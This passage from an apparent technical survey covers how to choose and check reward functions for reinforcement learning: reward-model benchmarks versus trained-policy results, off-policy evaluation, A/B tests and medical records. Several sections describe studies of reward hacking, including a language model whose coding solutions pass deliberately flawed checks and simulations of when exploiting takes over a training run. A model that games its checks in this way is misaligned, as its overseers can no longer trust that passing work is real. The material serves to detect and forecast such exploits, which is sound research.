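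Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models on seven sets of tasks and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark score and its best-of-16 result. They used a fairly weak starting model, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the reward model's choice of response mattered little.

### From test scores to trained policies

The same researchers then trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 of the reward models. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm, and averaged the trained model's scores on nine tasks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1. In the table, "same lineage" means the reward model and the policy were built from the same family of fine-tuned models.

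| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

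The three reward models from a different lineage scored highest on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, but PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Across all 17 reward models, the rank correlation with the PPO result is −0.04 for the RewardBench 2 score and 0.13 for best-of-16. Both tests identify the two worst reward models, but neither can order the nine in the first row, whose PPO results differ by only 1.2 points. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training settings, so their PPO results are somewhat better than a designer should expect from a single run.

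Training with the five reward models that score highest on the benchmark, instead of only the top one, reduces the regret from 6.2 points to 0.3. Training could gain at most 6.6 points. Alternatively, the designer can first remove candidates from another lineage. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model. They also found that reward models slightly prefer responses from the model they were built on, but this doesn't prove that the preference causes the poor PPO results.

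A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy for reasons other than lineage. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two types of reward model that pick the better of two stories, one that reasons before choosing and one that only gives its choice. The reasoning type was more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but the other type trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Some reasoning models saved partway through training also trained better policies than their more accurate final versions.

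The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the researchers trained the two types of reward model with different methods. They also rated the policies with a large reward model that doesn't reason, which could favour policies trained with reward models of the same type. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive overall.

*R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.366 between reward models' accuracy on one set of fixed responses and the trained policies' performance. The correlation was 0.947 for a score that also checks the reward model's reasoning. All the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Accuracy might therefore predict better among reward models that differ more. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between original RewardBench scores and training results among the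 top reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much better with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model as the trusted measure. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain on the trusted measure was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. Their explanation is that training depends on how likely each response is as well as on its rank.

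PPO is a *policy gradient* method, which makes responses more likely if they score above the policy's current average. In Shang and colleagues' simplest model, the push on response y is

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. The next table is an example with three responses. In the last two columns, the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response the lowest reward.

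| Response | Probability | True reward | Push | Wrong reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1 | +0.014 | 1 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | +0.372 | −1 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 0.69 | −1 | −0.386 | −1 | −0.014 |

With the true reward, the push on the mediocre response is about 26 times as strong as that on the excellent one. The policy soon writes mediocre responses nearly all the time, and training then stalls because the excellent response is rare and only slightly better than average. With the wrong reward, only the excellent response gains. The error lowers ranking accuracy but can speed up training. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

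Other errors make little difference. If a bad response scores too high but still below the policy's average, training generally still makes it less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore these errors. This usually improved its correlation with the training results, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. The adjusted accuracy depends on the policy, so a designer has to recalculate it for each starting model.

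Errors on very unlikely responses also matter little if training is short enough. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, a response counts as safe if its starting probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In their simplest model, each extra unit of the model's training time divides the threshold by about 22,000. An exploit that is too rare to matter in a short run can therefore dominate a longer one.

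*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in RL than a less accurate one. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 0 and 1, and another scores them 0.50 and 0.51. Best-of-n picks the same response with both, but the policy gradient is 100 times smaller with the second. Some algorithms divide rewards by their standard deviation, which removes this particular difference.

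### Raising n to expose a faulty reward

Best-of-n can show whether a reward model remains reliable under stronger selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) increased n to 512 with a small language model. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On another set, of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. As n grew, the reward model increasingly picked unusual responses that it scored too high.

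A designer can draw 512 responses per prompt once, then use them to plot the trusted measure of the best-of-n response against n for every candidate reward. If the curve falls, selecting responses with that candidate already makes them worse, and training is likely to make this worse. A rising curve is weaker evidence, because best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model, while RL has no such limit. An exploit that the starting model produces once in 10,000 responses appears among 16 samples for only 0.16% of prompts, and among 512 samples for about 5%.

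### Estimating the rate of rare exploits

Designers would therefore like to detect exploits while they are still rare. Watching the reward early in training isn't enough for this. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the best language model scored 0.43 at forecasting reward curves during RL, and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. Every forecaster trained on public runs did worse on RL runs than repeating the last value, and no method reliably identified failing runs in advance.

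The research group EleutherAI tried importance sampling in 2026. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model coding problems with deliberately flawed automatic checks, and counted a solution as an exploit if it passed the flawed check but failed a strict one. Direct sampling seldom finds rare exploits, so they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on exploits. This copy wrote the opening words of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. The importance weights corrected for how much more likely each opening was under the second model than under the original. The table compares the estimates with rates measured by sampling without these openings.

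| Checkpoint | IS estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate is uncertain because it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. But even if the true rate were ten times lower, the estimate would still be about 10,000 times too low. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. By checkpoint 100, the estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

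The early estimates fail because the second model usually writes openings that show an intention to exploit the check, while 35 of the 56 exploits measured at checkpoint 15 followed reasoning with no such sign. A typical sample therefore misses the openings that account for most of the true rate, just as a log of 20 junctions usually misses the episodes that matter.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. The researchers fitted a line to each exploit type's early estimates and used its slope to predict whether the rate would ever exceed 10%, which it did in six of the 16 cases. They measured success by the AUC, which is the share of all pairs of one case that exceeded 10% and one that did not in which the first had the higher slope. The AUC was 0.90 with the first few steps of training and 1.00 with data up to about step 14. When an unrelated language model wrote the openings, the AUC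 was only 0.27 and 0.52 over the same two periods.

EleutherAI's researchers consider this test too easy. They trained the model on examples of exploits instead of using RL, and eight of the ten negative cases came from control models that were not trained on such examples. A method could score well just by identifying which model was trained on exploits. The other two negative cases came from the same model as the positive ones, but two are too few to show that the method can predict which exploits will emerge within a single run.

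A designer could use the slope during training as an additional warning of known types of exploits. It can't guarantee that a reward is safe, and calculating it requires several checkpoints, so the designer has to start training on each candidate before getting any forecast.

### Simulating when exploiting takes over

SimHack makes its forecast before the target run starts. Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of exploiting as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. Because the initial rate doesn't determine the onset, their simulator follows how training changes the model's behaviour on every prompt:

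1. Sample responses from the untrained model to estimate three probabilities for each prompt: a correct response, an exploit, and anything else.
2. Pick the prompts that the planned training recipe would use at this step, and draw simulated responses from their probabilities.
3. Subtract the prompt's average reward from each response's reward and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Use the results to update the probabilities for all prompts.
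5. Repeat to the end of the run, then simulate many more runs to get a distribution of onsets.

The fourth step works with log-odds. Let Δ be how far training has moved the log-odds of an exploit, relative to "anything else", on one prompt. The simulator keeps a similar number for correct responses. The update is

g = A·Δ + b

M ← β·M + (1 − β)·g

Δ ← Δ + ρ·M

A strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made, and b adds new ones. The simulator calculates both from the responses drawn in this step. M smooths the changes over time, β sets the amount of smoothing, and ρ follows the learning rate. Suppose a prompt starts with a 30% chance of a correct response, a 1% chance of an exploit and a 69% chance of anything else. If only the exploit's log-odds change, Δ = 3 raises its probability to about 17%, and Δ = 4.6 raises it to about half.

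An exploit on one prompt can also make exploits more likely on others. With 992 prompts and two tracked behaviours, there are almost four million such effects, too many to learn separately. SimHack therefore gives each behaviour on each prompt two short vectors, a "sender" and a "receiver", and calculates the effect of one behaviour on another from the product of the first's sender vector and the second's receiver vector. It learns the vectors and β from complete training runs on a smaller model.

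The third step helps explain why the number of samples per prompt matters. If all responses to a prompt get the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% per response appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 responses but in 6.2% of groups of 64. In real runs, Deng and colleagues found that larger groups can make the onset earlier.

They fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. These recipes differed in learning rate, samples per prompt or prompt order. For comparison, they predicted each recipe's onset from five real runs of that recipe.

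| Prediction from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The real runs do worse partly because onset varies so much between runs that five runs give only a rough median. The average includes one recipe on which neither method had any error, probably because exploiting never reached half in its runs, in which case the researchers record the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. Eight recipes is also a small sample for a rank correlation.

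The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves computation when it replaces three or more large runs. The method also requires the initial probabilities. To get them, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each problem, about a million in all.

The predictions proved useful in real training. With four prompt orderings chosen using SimHack, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings of the same prompts, and the rate of correct solutions before onset was slightly higher.

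SimHack's results support comparing recipes, but not reward functions, because every recipe in a comparison uses the same reward. The update in the third step uses the reward, so a designer could in principle substitute another candidate's rewards there. But Deng and colleagues didn't test this, and a different reward may have exploits that the three categories don't capture. SimHack also learns from exploits in the smaller runs, so it needs an exploit that has already appeared in those runs and that somebody can already detect.

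### Low effective sample size as a warning

A low effective sample size (ESS) might itself be a sign of exploiting if the exploit takes a policy far from the log. In August 2026, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tested this idea with a small language model that plays Wordle. The model chooses from 156 words, so its action probabilities can be computed exactly. The log contains 2,000 games, with 15% random exploration.

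The flawed reward gives credit for partial progress, and the trusted measure gives more credit for solving a game in fewer turns. The researcher classified a policy as exploiting the flawed reward if it scored higher than the starting model on that reward but lower on the trusted measure. In the table, ESS is expressed as a share of the log, and "rare words" is the share of a policy's guesses that the logging policy would rarely make except through random exploration.

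| Policy | ESS | Estimated reward | True reward | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless change | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, not exploiting | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 0.02 |
| Worse on both measures | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.12 |
| Better on both measures | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.01 |
| Exploiting, mild | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 0.16 |
| Exploiting, solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 0.15 |
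| Exploiting, severe | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.15 |

Every exploiting policy had an ESS that rounded to 0.00, but the best benign policy's ESS was 0.03, also below the threshold of 0.05 that the researcher had set in advance. An alarm based on ESS would have flagged the best policy and passed the one that was worse on both measures. Estimates were accurate to within about 0.015 when ESS was above the threshold. Some estimates below it were also accurate, but a designer without the true values couldn't tell which.

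The researcher then compared an exploiting policy with a benign one whose weights had similar variance. The researcher had decided in advance how to test whether a statistic detects exploiting rather than distance from the log, and none of the six statistics, including ESS, passed.

The share of rare words looks more promising, because it was at most 0.05 for the benign policies in the table and at least 0.12 for the others. However, the study included another policy with a share of 0.12, which first seemed to be exploiting its reward, but the trusted measure barely changed in two repeats of its training. The share could help a designer decide which policies to test first, but it doesn't show that a policy is exploiting its reward. An exploit that uses only familiar words might not raise it.

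The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one logging policy, one flawed reward and, for the OPE results, a single random seed. Seven attempts to produce an exploiting policy with RL failed, although in one of them exploiting appeared partway through training and disappeared by the end. The researcher instead trained the exploiting policies to imitate a scripted player. Policies that discover an exploit during RL might leave different traces.

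The estimates in the table are also for the flawed reward, so even perfect estimates would have ranked two exploiting policies above the best benign one. The trusted measure avoids this only if it is detailed enough to detect the damage. One exploiting policy solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53% for the starting model, so counting only solved games would have shown an improvement.

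## Confirming a shortlist with real runs, and what to do when none are possible

Offline scoring takes so little computation that a designer can apply it to every candidate reward function, but only real interaction shows how an agent behaves outside the logged data. Some designers can run much more of it than others. A simulated robot can train all week, and a payments company can try a new policy on some of its customers, but a hospital may be unable to try one at all.

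### Adding short runs to the log

If a simulator is available, the designer can briefly train an agent on each shortlisted candidate and add the agent's episodes to the log. The designer then relabels the larger log with every candidate, including those that missed the shortlist, and repeats the offline training and scoring.

This recovers some of the missing coverage because an agent trained on a candidate seeks out the behaviour it rewards. Suppose the cleaning robot's log has 10,000 steps and no bin-emptying, so candidates A and C must get the same score. A short run on A adds 2,000 steps, and the robot empties its bin on 200 of them. A and C now have different labels on those 200 steps. The robot empties its bin on one step in 60 of the combined log, and the dumping policy does so on two steps in ten, so the coverage ratio for that action falls from infinity to about 12. Offline RL on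 A can now learn the dumping policy, and OPE can estimate how much dirt that policy leaves. The new steps can also expose other candidates that reward collecting the same dirt twice, even if the designer never trains an agent on them.

It is safer to add episodes for every finalist before comparing them, because adding episodes for only some would make coverage uneven and bias the second round of scores.

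Short runs also show only the start of training. In the Gran Turismo search described earlier, they were a fifth of the full length. If exploits were equally likely to begin at any point in training, runs that short would reveal one in five. They are even less likely to reveal exploits that require skill, such as the dumping trick, which is useless to a robot that hasn't yet learned to collect dirt. SimHack checks for later exploits, but only those that have already appeared in complete runs of a smaller model. The finalists therefore still need full training runs.

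### Choosing rewards with probe runs

Wang and colleagues, whose rule for detecting reward flooding we described earlier, used short "probe" runs to choose and revise rewards written by a language model. Their main tasks were grid puzzles, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. A full run took 3,000 episodes and a probe took 500.

In one experiment, researchers generated three reward functions, ran a probe on each, and trained fully on the best. This took 4,500 episodes, half as many as three full runs would have taken. Agents succeeded 92% of the time on the puzzle DoorKey, compared with 58% when trained on a single reward function without a probe. On the harder KeyCorridor, success rose from 31% to 60%.

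Probes that are too short can mislead. In a version where the language model revised its reward after each probe, success on KeyCorridor was 49% with 300-episode probes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the difference between the first two means little. On DoorKey, one of the three runs with 300-episode probes ended with no successes, while the other two succeeded.

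The reward-flooding rule, which flags high returns with few successes, also caused harm. When the researchers removed it, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, again over three runs, which suggests that false alarms had led the language model to make good rewards worse. Simulated running tasks have no success criterion, so the software recorded every episode as a failure. The rule therefore raised an alarm after every probe, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward in response.

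The number of runs each finalist needs depends on the task. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five rewards with five random seeds each. The choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in results on DoorKey, but only 7% on the simulated hopper. These estimates are very uncertain (66% to 100% on DoorKey and 0% to 63% on the hopper), but one run per finalist would probably be enough on DoorKey and provide little information about the reward on the hopper.

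### Sharing out the training time

Probes give every candidate the same amount of training, even when some are clearly failing. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, let the results decide how long each candidate trains. Their method, Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization (ORSO), works as follows:

1. Start a separate policy for each candidate.
2. Choose a candidate and train its policy for about a hundredth of a full run.
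3. Measure the policy on the trusted measure and update the candidate's record.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the best policy and its reward.

In the second step, always training the current leader may miss a candidate that improves slowly at first, but splitting training time equally leaves too little for the best candidate. The rule that worked best on average trains a weaker candidate only until its accumulated shortfall matches the best candidate's.

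The researchers tested ORSO on six simulated control tasks, choosing among 4 to 16 rewards at a time with budgets of 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. With the largest budget, ORSO scored 56% higher on the trusted measure than training each candidate to completion. On one GPU, it matched the performance of human-written rewards about as quickly as that simpler method did on up to eight GPUs. With a budget of 15 full runs, it also found a good reward for a simulated walking robot from sets of 48 and 96 candidates. Selection rules that committed early did not beat the human-written reward on average in those larger tests.

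ORSO's guarantee assumes that one candidate leads throughout and that its average result keeps improving. A candidate that leads early breaks this assumption if the agent trained on it later finds an exploit. ORSO limits the damage by keeping the best policy it has seen, provided the exploit lowers the score on the trusted measure. But the reward is still faulty, so a designer who trains a new agent on it for longer may encounter the exploit. ORSO also can't help when no program can compute the trusted measure, for example when the designer wants a robot to walk with a pleasant gait.

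The experiments did not use offline scores. A designer could use these scores to decide which candidates ORSO trains first, and the early training results would then correct the worst errors in them.

### Testing finished policies on a real robot

A robot may be too slow or fragile for training policies from scratch but still able to run finished ones for a few hundred episodes. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen et al., 2021) combines such episodes with OPE. The method treats the OPE estimate and each real episode as noisy measurements of a policy's value, and gives more weight to the more precise measurements.

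Suppose OPE estimates a policy's value as 80, with a standard error of 10, and four real episodes average 60. If single episodes have a standard deviation of 20, the average of four also has a standard error of 10. The combined estimate is then 70, with a standard error of about 7.

The method adds a margin for uncertainty to each policy's estimate and next runs the policy with the highest total. With a margin of one standard error, the policy above gets 77. A policy that has not yet run, with an OPE estimate of 68 and a standard error of 10, gets 78, so it runs next.

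The method also assumes that policies with similar actions have similar values, so it can use each episode to estimate the values of several policies. It measures similarity by comparing the policies' actions in logged states. This helps when there are hundreds of policies, but it could mislead a designer looking for exploits. For example, one cleaning robot might wait once the floor is clean, while another empties its bin back onto the floor. The two may act identically in most logged states, but the second leaves the floor dirty.

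In tests with 200 policies for a simulated robot arm, the method cut the regret of OPE's top choice by more than half within 100 episodes. Without the OPE estimates, its regret was still higher than OPE's after 100 episodes. On a real robot that stacks objects, OPE already ranked the policies very well, but the method improved on it after fewer than 200 tests of five stacking attempts each. But Konyushkova and colleagues found that, with a budget of 50 episodes on simulated control tasks, ignoring the OPE estimates could work better than starting from poor ones, such as those from importance sampling.

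They used the new episodes only to update the policies' values. A designer could also add those episodes to the log and run OPE again. Either way, these tests don't show how an agent retrained on the same reward would behave.

### A budget for forty candidates

Suppose a designer has 40 candidates, a full training run takes 100 GPU-hours, and offline training and scoring take 2 GPU-hours per candidate. Full runs for all 40 would take 4,000 GPU-hours. Scoring all 40 offline and then doing full runs for the top five would take 80 + 500 = 580 GPU-hours.

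The best candidate may not be in the top five. If the designer notices this because none of the five agents is good enough, they can train on the other 35, which takes another 3,500 hours. With this fallback, shortlisting still saves time on average unless the shortlist fails more than 3,420/3,500, or about 98%, of the time.

More often, one of the five agents will be acceptable and the designer will never learn that a better candidate existed. If the lost improvement is worth L GPU-hours, the expected loss equals the 3,420-hour saving when the chance of losing the best candidate is 3,420/L. That chance is 34% if the improvement is worth 10,000 hours and 3.4% if it is worth 100,000.

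The next table gives the approximate chance that the best of 40 candidates is not among the finalists, assuming true values and scores are normally distributed. The first row corresponds to choosing finalists at random. The correlations of 0.48 and 0.69 come from the illustration in the section on ranking.

| Correlation between score and outcome | Best candidate lost with five finalists (580 hours) | Best candidate lost with ten finalists (1,080 hours) |
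|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 75% |
| 0.48 | 55% | 34% |
| 0.69 | 33% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 2% |

If L is 10,000 hours and the correlation is 0.69, the expected total for five finalists is 580 + 3,300 = 3,880 hours, only slightly less than full training on all 40 candidates. Ten finalists require 1,080 + 1,500 = 2,580 hours. With a correlation of 0.48, the totals rise to 6,080 and 4,480 hours, so full training on all 40 would be better. These totals probably overstate the loss, because the best finalist may be nearly as good as the candidate it replaces. Training on all 40 can also pick the wrong winner if results vary between seeds.

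### Live tests in recommendation and payments

In recommendation systems, candidate rewards are often different weightings of several outcomes, as in the Pinterest system described earlier. If the company deploys the policy it trained offline, it doesn't have to predict how a retrained agent would behave. It can check its estimate with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new policy and compares their results with those of users on the old one.

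In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018), Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues compared offline estimates with the results of 39 A/B tests at the advertising company Criteo. For each test, they used the old policy's log to estimate how much the new policy would change a measure based on clicks.

Each recommendation is a single decision, so its importance weight is not a long product of ratios. But the action is a ranked list of products, and the number of possible lists is enormous. In one test, keeping the variance acceptable required capping the weights below about 100, but guaranteeing low bias required a cap above 10²³. The researchers used a cap of 100 and tried several ways to correct the resulting bias.

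Their example shows why the correction matters. Registered customers are 10% of users and earn the company 10 each under the old policy. The rest earn it 1 each, so the average is 1.9. A new policy raises the first figure to 12, and the true average to 2.1. Suppose the cap removes 30% of the weight on registered customers and none on the others. Dividing by the total remaining weight gives

(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8

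The better policy now looks worse than the old one. Correcting each group separately restores the right answer of 2.1.

| Correction for capping | Correlation with live results | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| One for all users | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| One for each group of similar situations | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| One for each situation | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

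The uncorrected estimates were always too low. Since more of the tests had positive results than negative ones, this made the correlation negative. Even the best method was wrong about 44% of the improvements it predicted, so it is useful for choosing what to test but can't replace the test. The estimates also used data from the same period as the live test, so they didn't have to allow for changes in users' behaviour, as ordinary screening does.

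Gilotte and colleagues argue that missing an improvement is much worse than wrongly predicting one, because a wrong prediction uses up one A/B test while a missed improvement is never tested. For the same reason, a designer who can do several real runs should keep doubtful candidates on the shortlist.

Adyen, a payments company, uses a recommender system to adjust payment requests so that banks are more likely to approve them. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) reports that 58% of the A/B tests in one internal analysis were flat or inconclusive, which wasted more than 20 weeks of testing a year. Adyen therefore began screening new policies offline.

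Its logs had no action probabilities, because the main policy always chose the action it rated highest. But some payments received a random action for exploration, and the probabilities for those are known. This leaves few usable records. If 5% of payments received a random choice among ten actions, a new deterministic policy would match the random action in only 0.5% of the log, or 5,000 payments in a million.

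Adyen also trained a model to predict the outcome of each action directly. Egg reports that it was about 80% accurate in A/B tests and that offline estimates correlated strongly with live results. The 80% is less impressive if it counts flat results as correct predictions, since always predicting "no difference" would be right 58% of the time. The projected benefit is also very uncertain, ranging from 9 to 54 million additional transactions over six months.

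### When no trial is possible

For medical treatment, researchers often have only hospital records. *medR* uses a language model to write rewards for three intensive-care tasks, which are treating sepsis, setting ventilators and choosing dialysis doses. The model selects the most relevant measurements, and clinicians check its choices. The model then writes several rewards. Each adds credit when a patient's measurements move towards healthy values and subtracts a penalty for treatment. The researchers select one reward by its scores on recorded patients and use it to train a policy offline.

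They used weighted importance sampling to compare this policy with policies trained on other rewards. They scored all the policies with a single reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than scoring each policy with the reward it was trained on. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
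| Trained on survival alone | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on a hand-written reward for progress | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained on medR's reward (GPT-4 version) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The paper summarises these results as improvements of 77%, 67% and 60% over clinicians. These percentages depend on where the scale's zero is set. Adding 100 points to every patient's total would turn the 77% into 93% without changing any treatment. The scores are also based on DeepSeek-R1's reward, so the percentages can't be read as improvements in survival.

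For dialysis, the table gives no basis for preferring medR's reward to survival alone, because the 95% intervals are almost identical (about −53 to −17 for medR and −51 to −17 for survival). The researchers also measured how often each policy agreed with clinicians' treatment of patients who survived, and this ranked the policies differently. Of the eight trained policies in the full comparison, the one trained on survival had the second-highest score but the second-lowest agreement on dialysis dose.

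The sepsis estimates have another problem. Among survivors, the medR policy chose the same doses as clinicians on about 28% of steps. Sepsis records run for up to 72 hourly steps, and if agreement were independent from hour to hour, the chance of matching on all 72 would be about one in 10⁴⁰. Agreement isn't independent, because doses often stay the same for hours, but complete matches are still likely to be very rare.

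Tang and Wiens describe the common remedy of giving the policy a small probability, such as 1%, of choosing some other action, so that every record has some weight. With 25 possible actions, however, a matching action has a probability of 0.99 and each mismatch about 0.0004. One more disagreement can therefore reduce the weight of a patient's record by a factor of about 2,400, and a handful of patients may still determine the estimate.

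Doctors may also respond to information that the records don't contain. Suppose two doses work equally well, but doctors give the high dose to the sicker half of patients. Of these, 30% die, compared with 10% of the others. If the records don't show who was sicker, OPE will estimate a 10% death rate for always giving the low dose, when the true rate would be 20%. More records from the same hospital would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. A randomised trial avoids this error because doctors don't choose who gets which dose.

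Without a trial, the designer can still reject a reward that gives higher totals to patients who deteriorated than to similar patients who recovered. The records can also reasonably support claims about small changes to current practice, because they contain many similar decisions. For larger changes, the designer can report only that one policy scored higher than another on a particular measure, with a particular estimator and effective sample size. If another reasonable measure or estimator changes the order, the records don't settle which reward is better.

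Clinicians can review the cases where a policy recommends something unusual, and may find dangerous advice that an average score can miss. A hospital can also run the policy silently, recording its recommendations while doctors treat patients as usual. This would show whether the policy works with live data and how often it departs from normal care, but not whether patients would have done better on the recommended treatment. *medR* calls prospective validation and human oversight essential before any clinical use.
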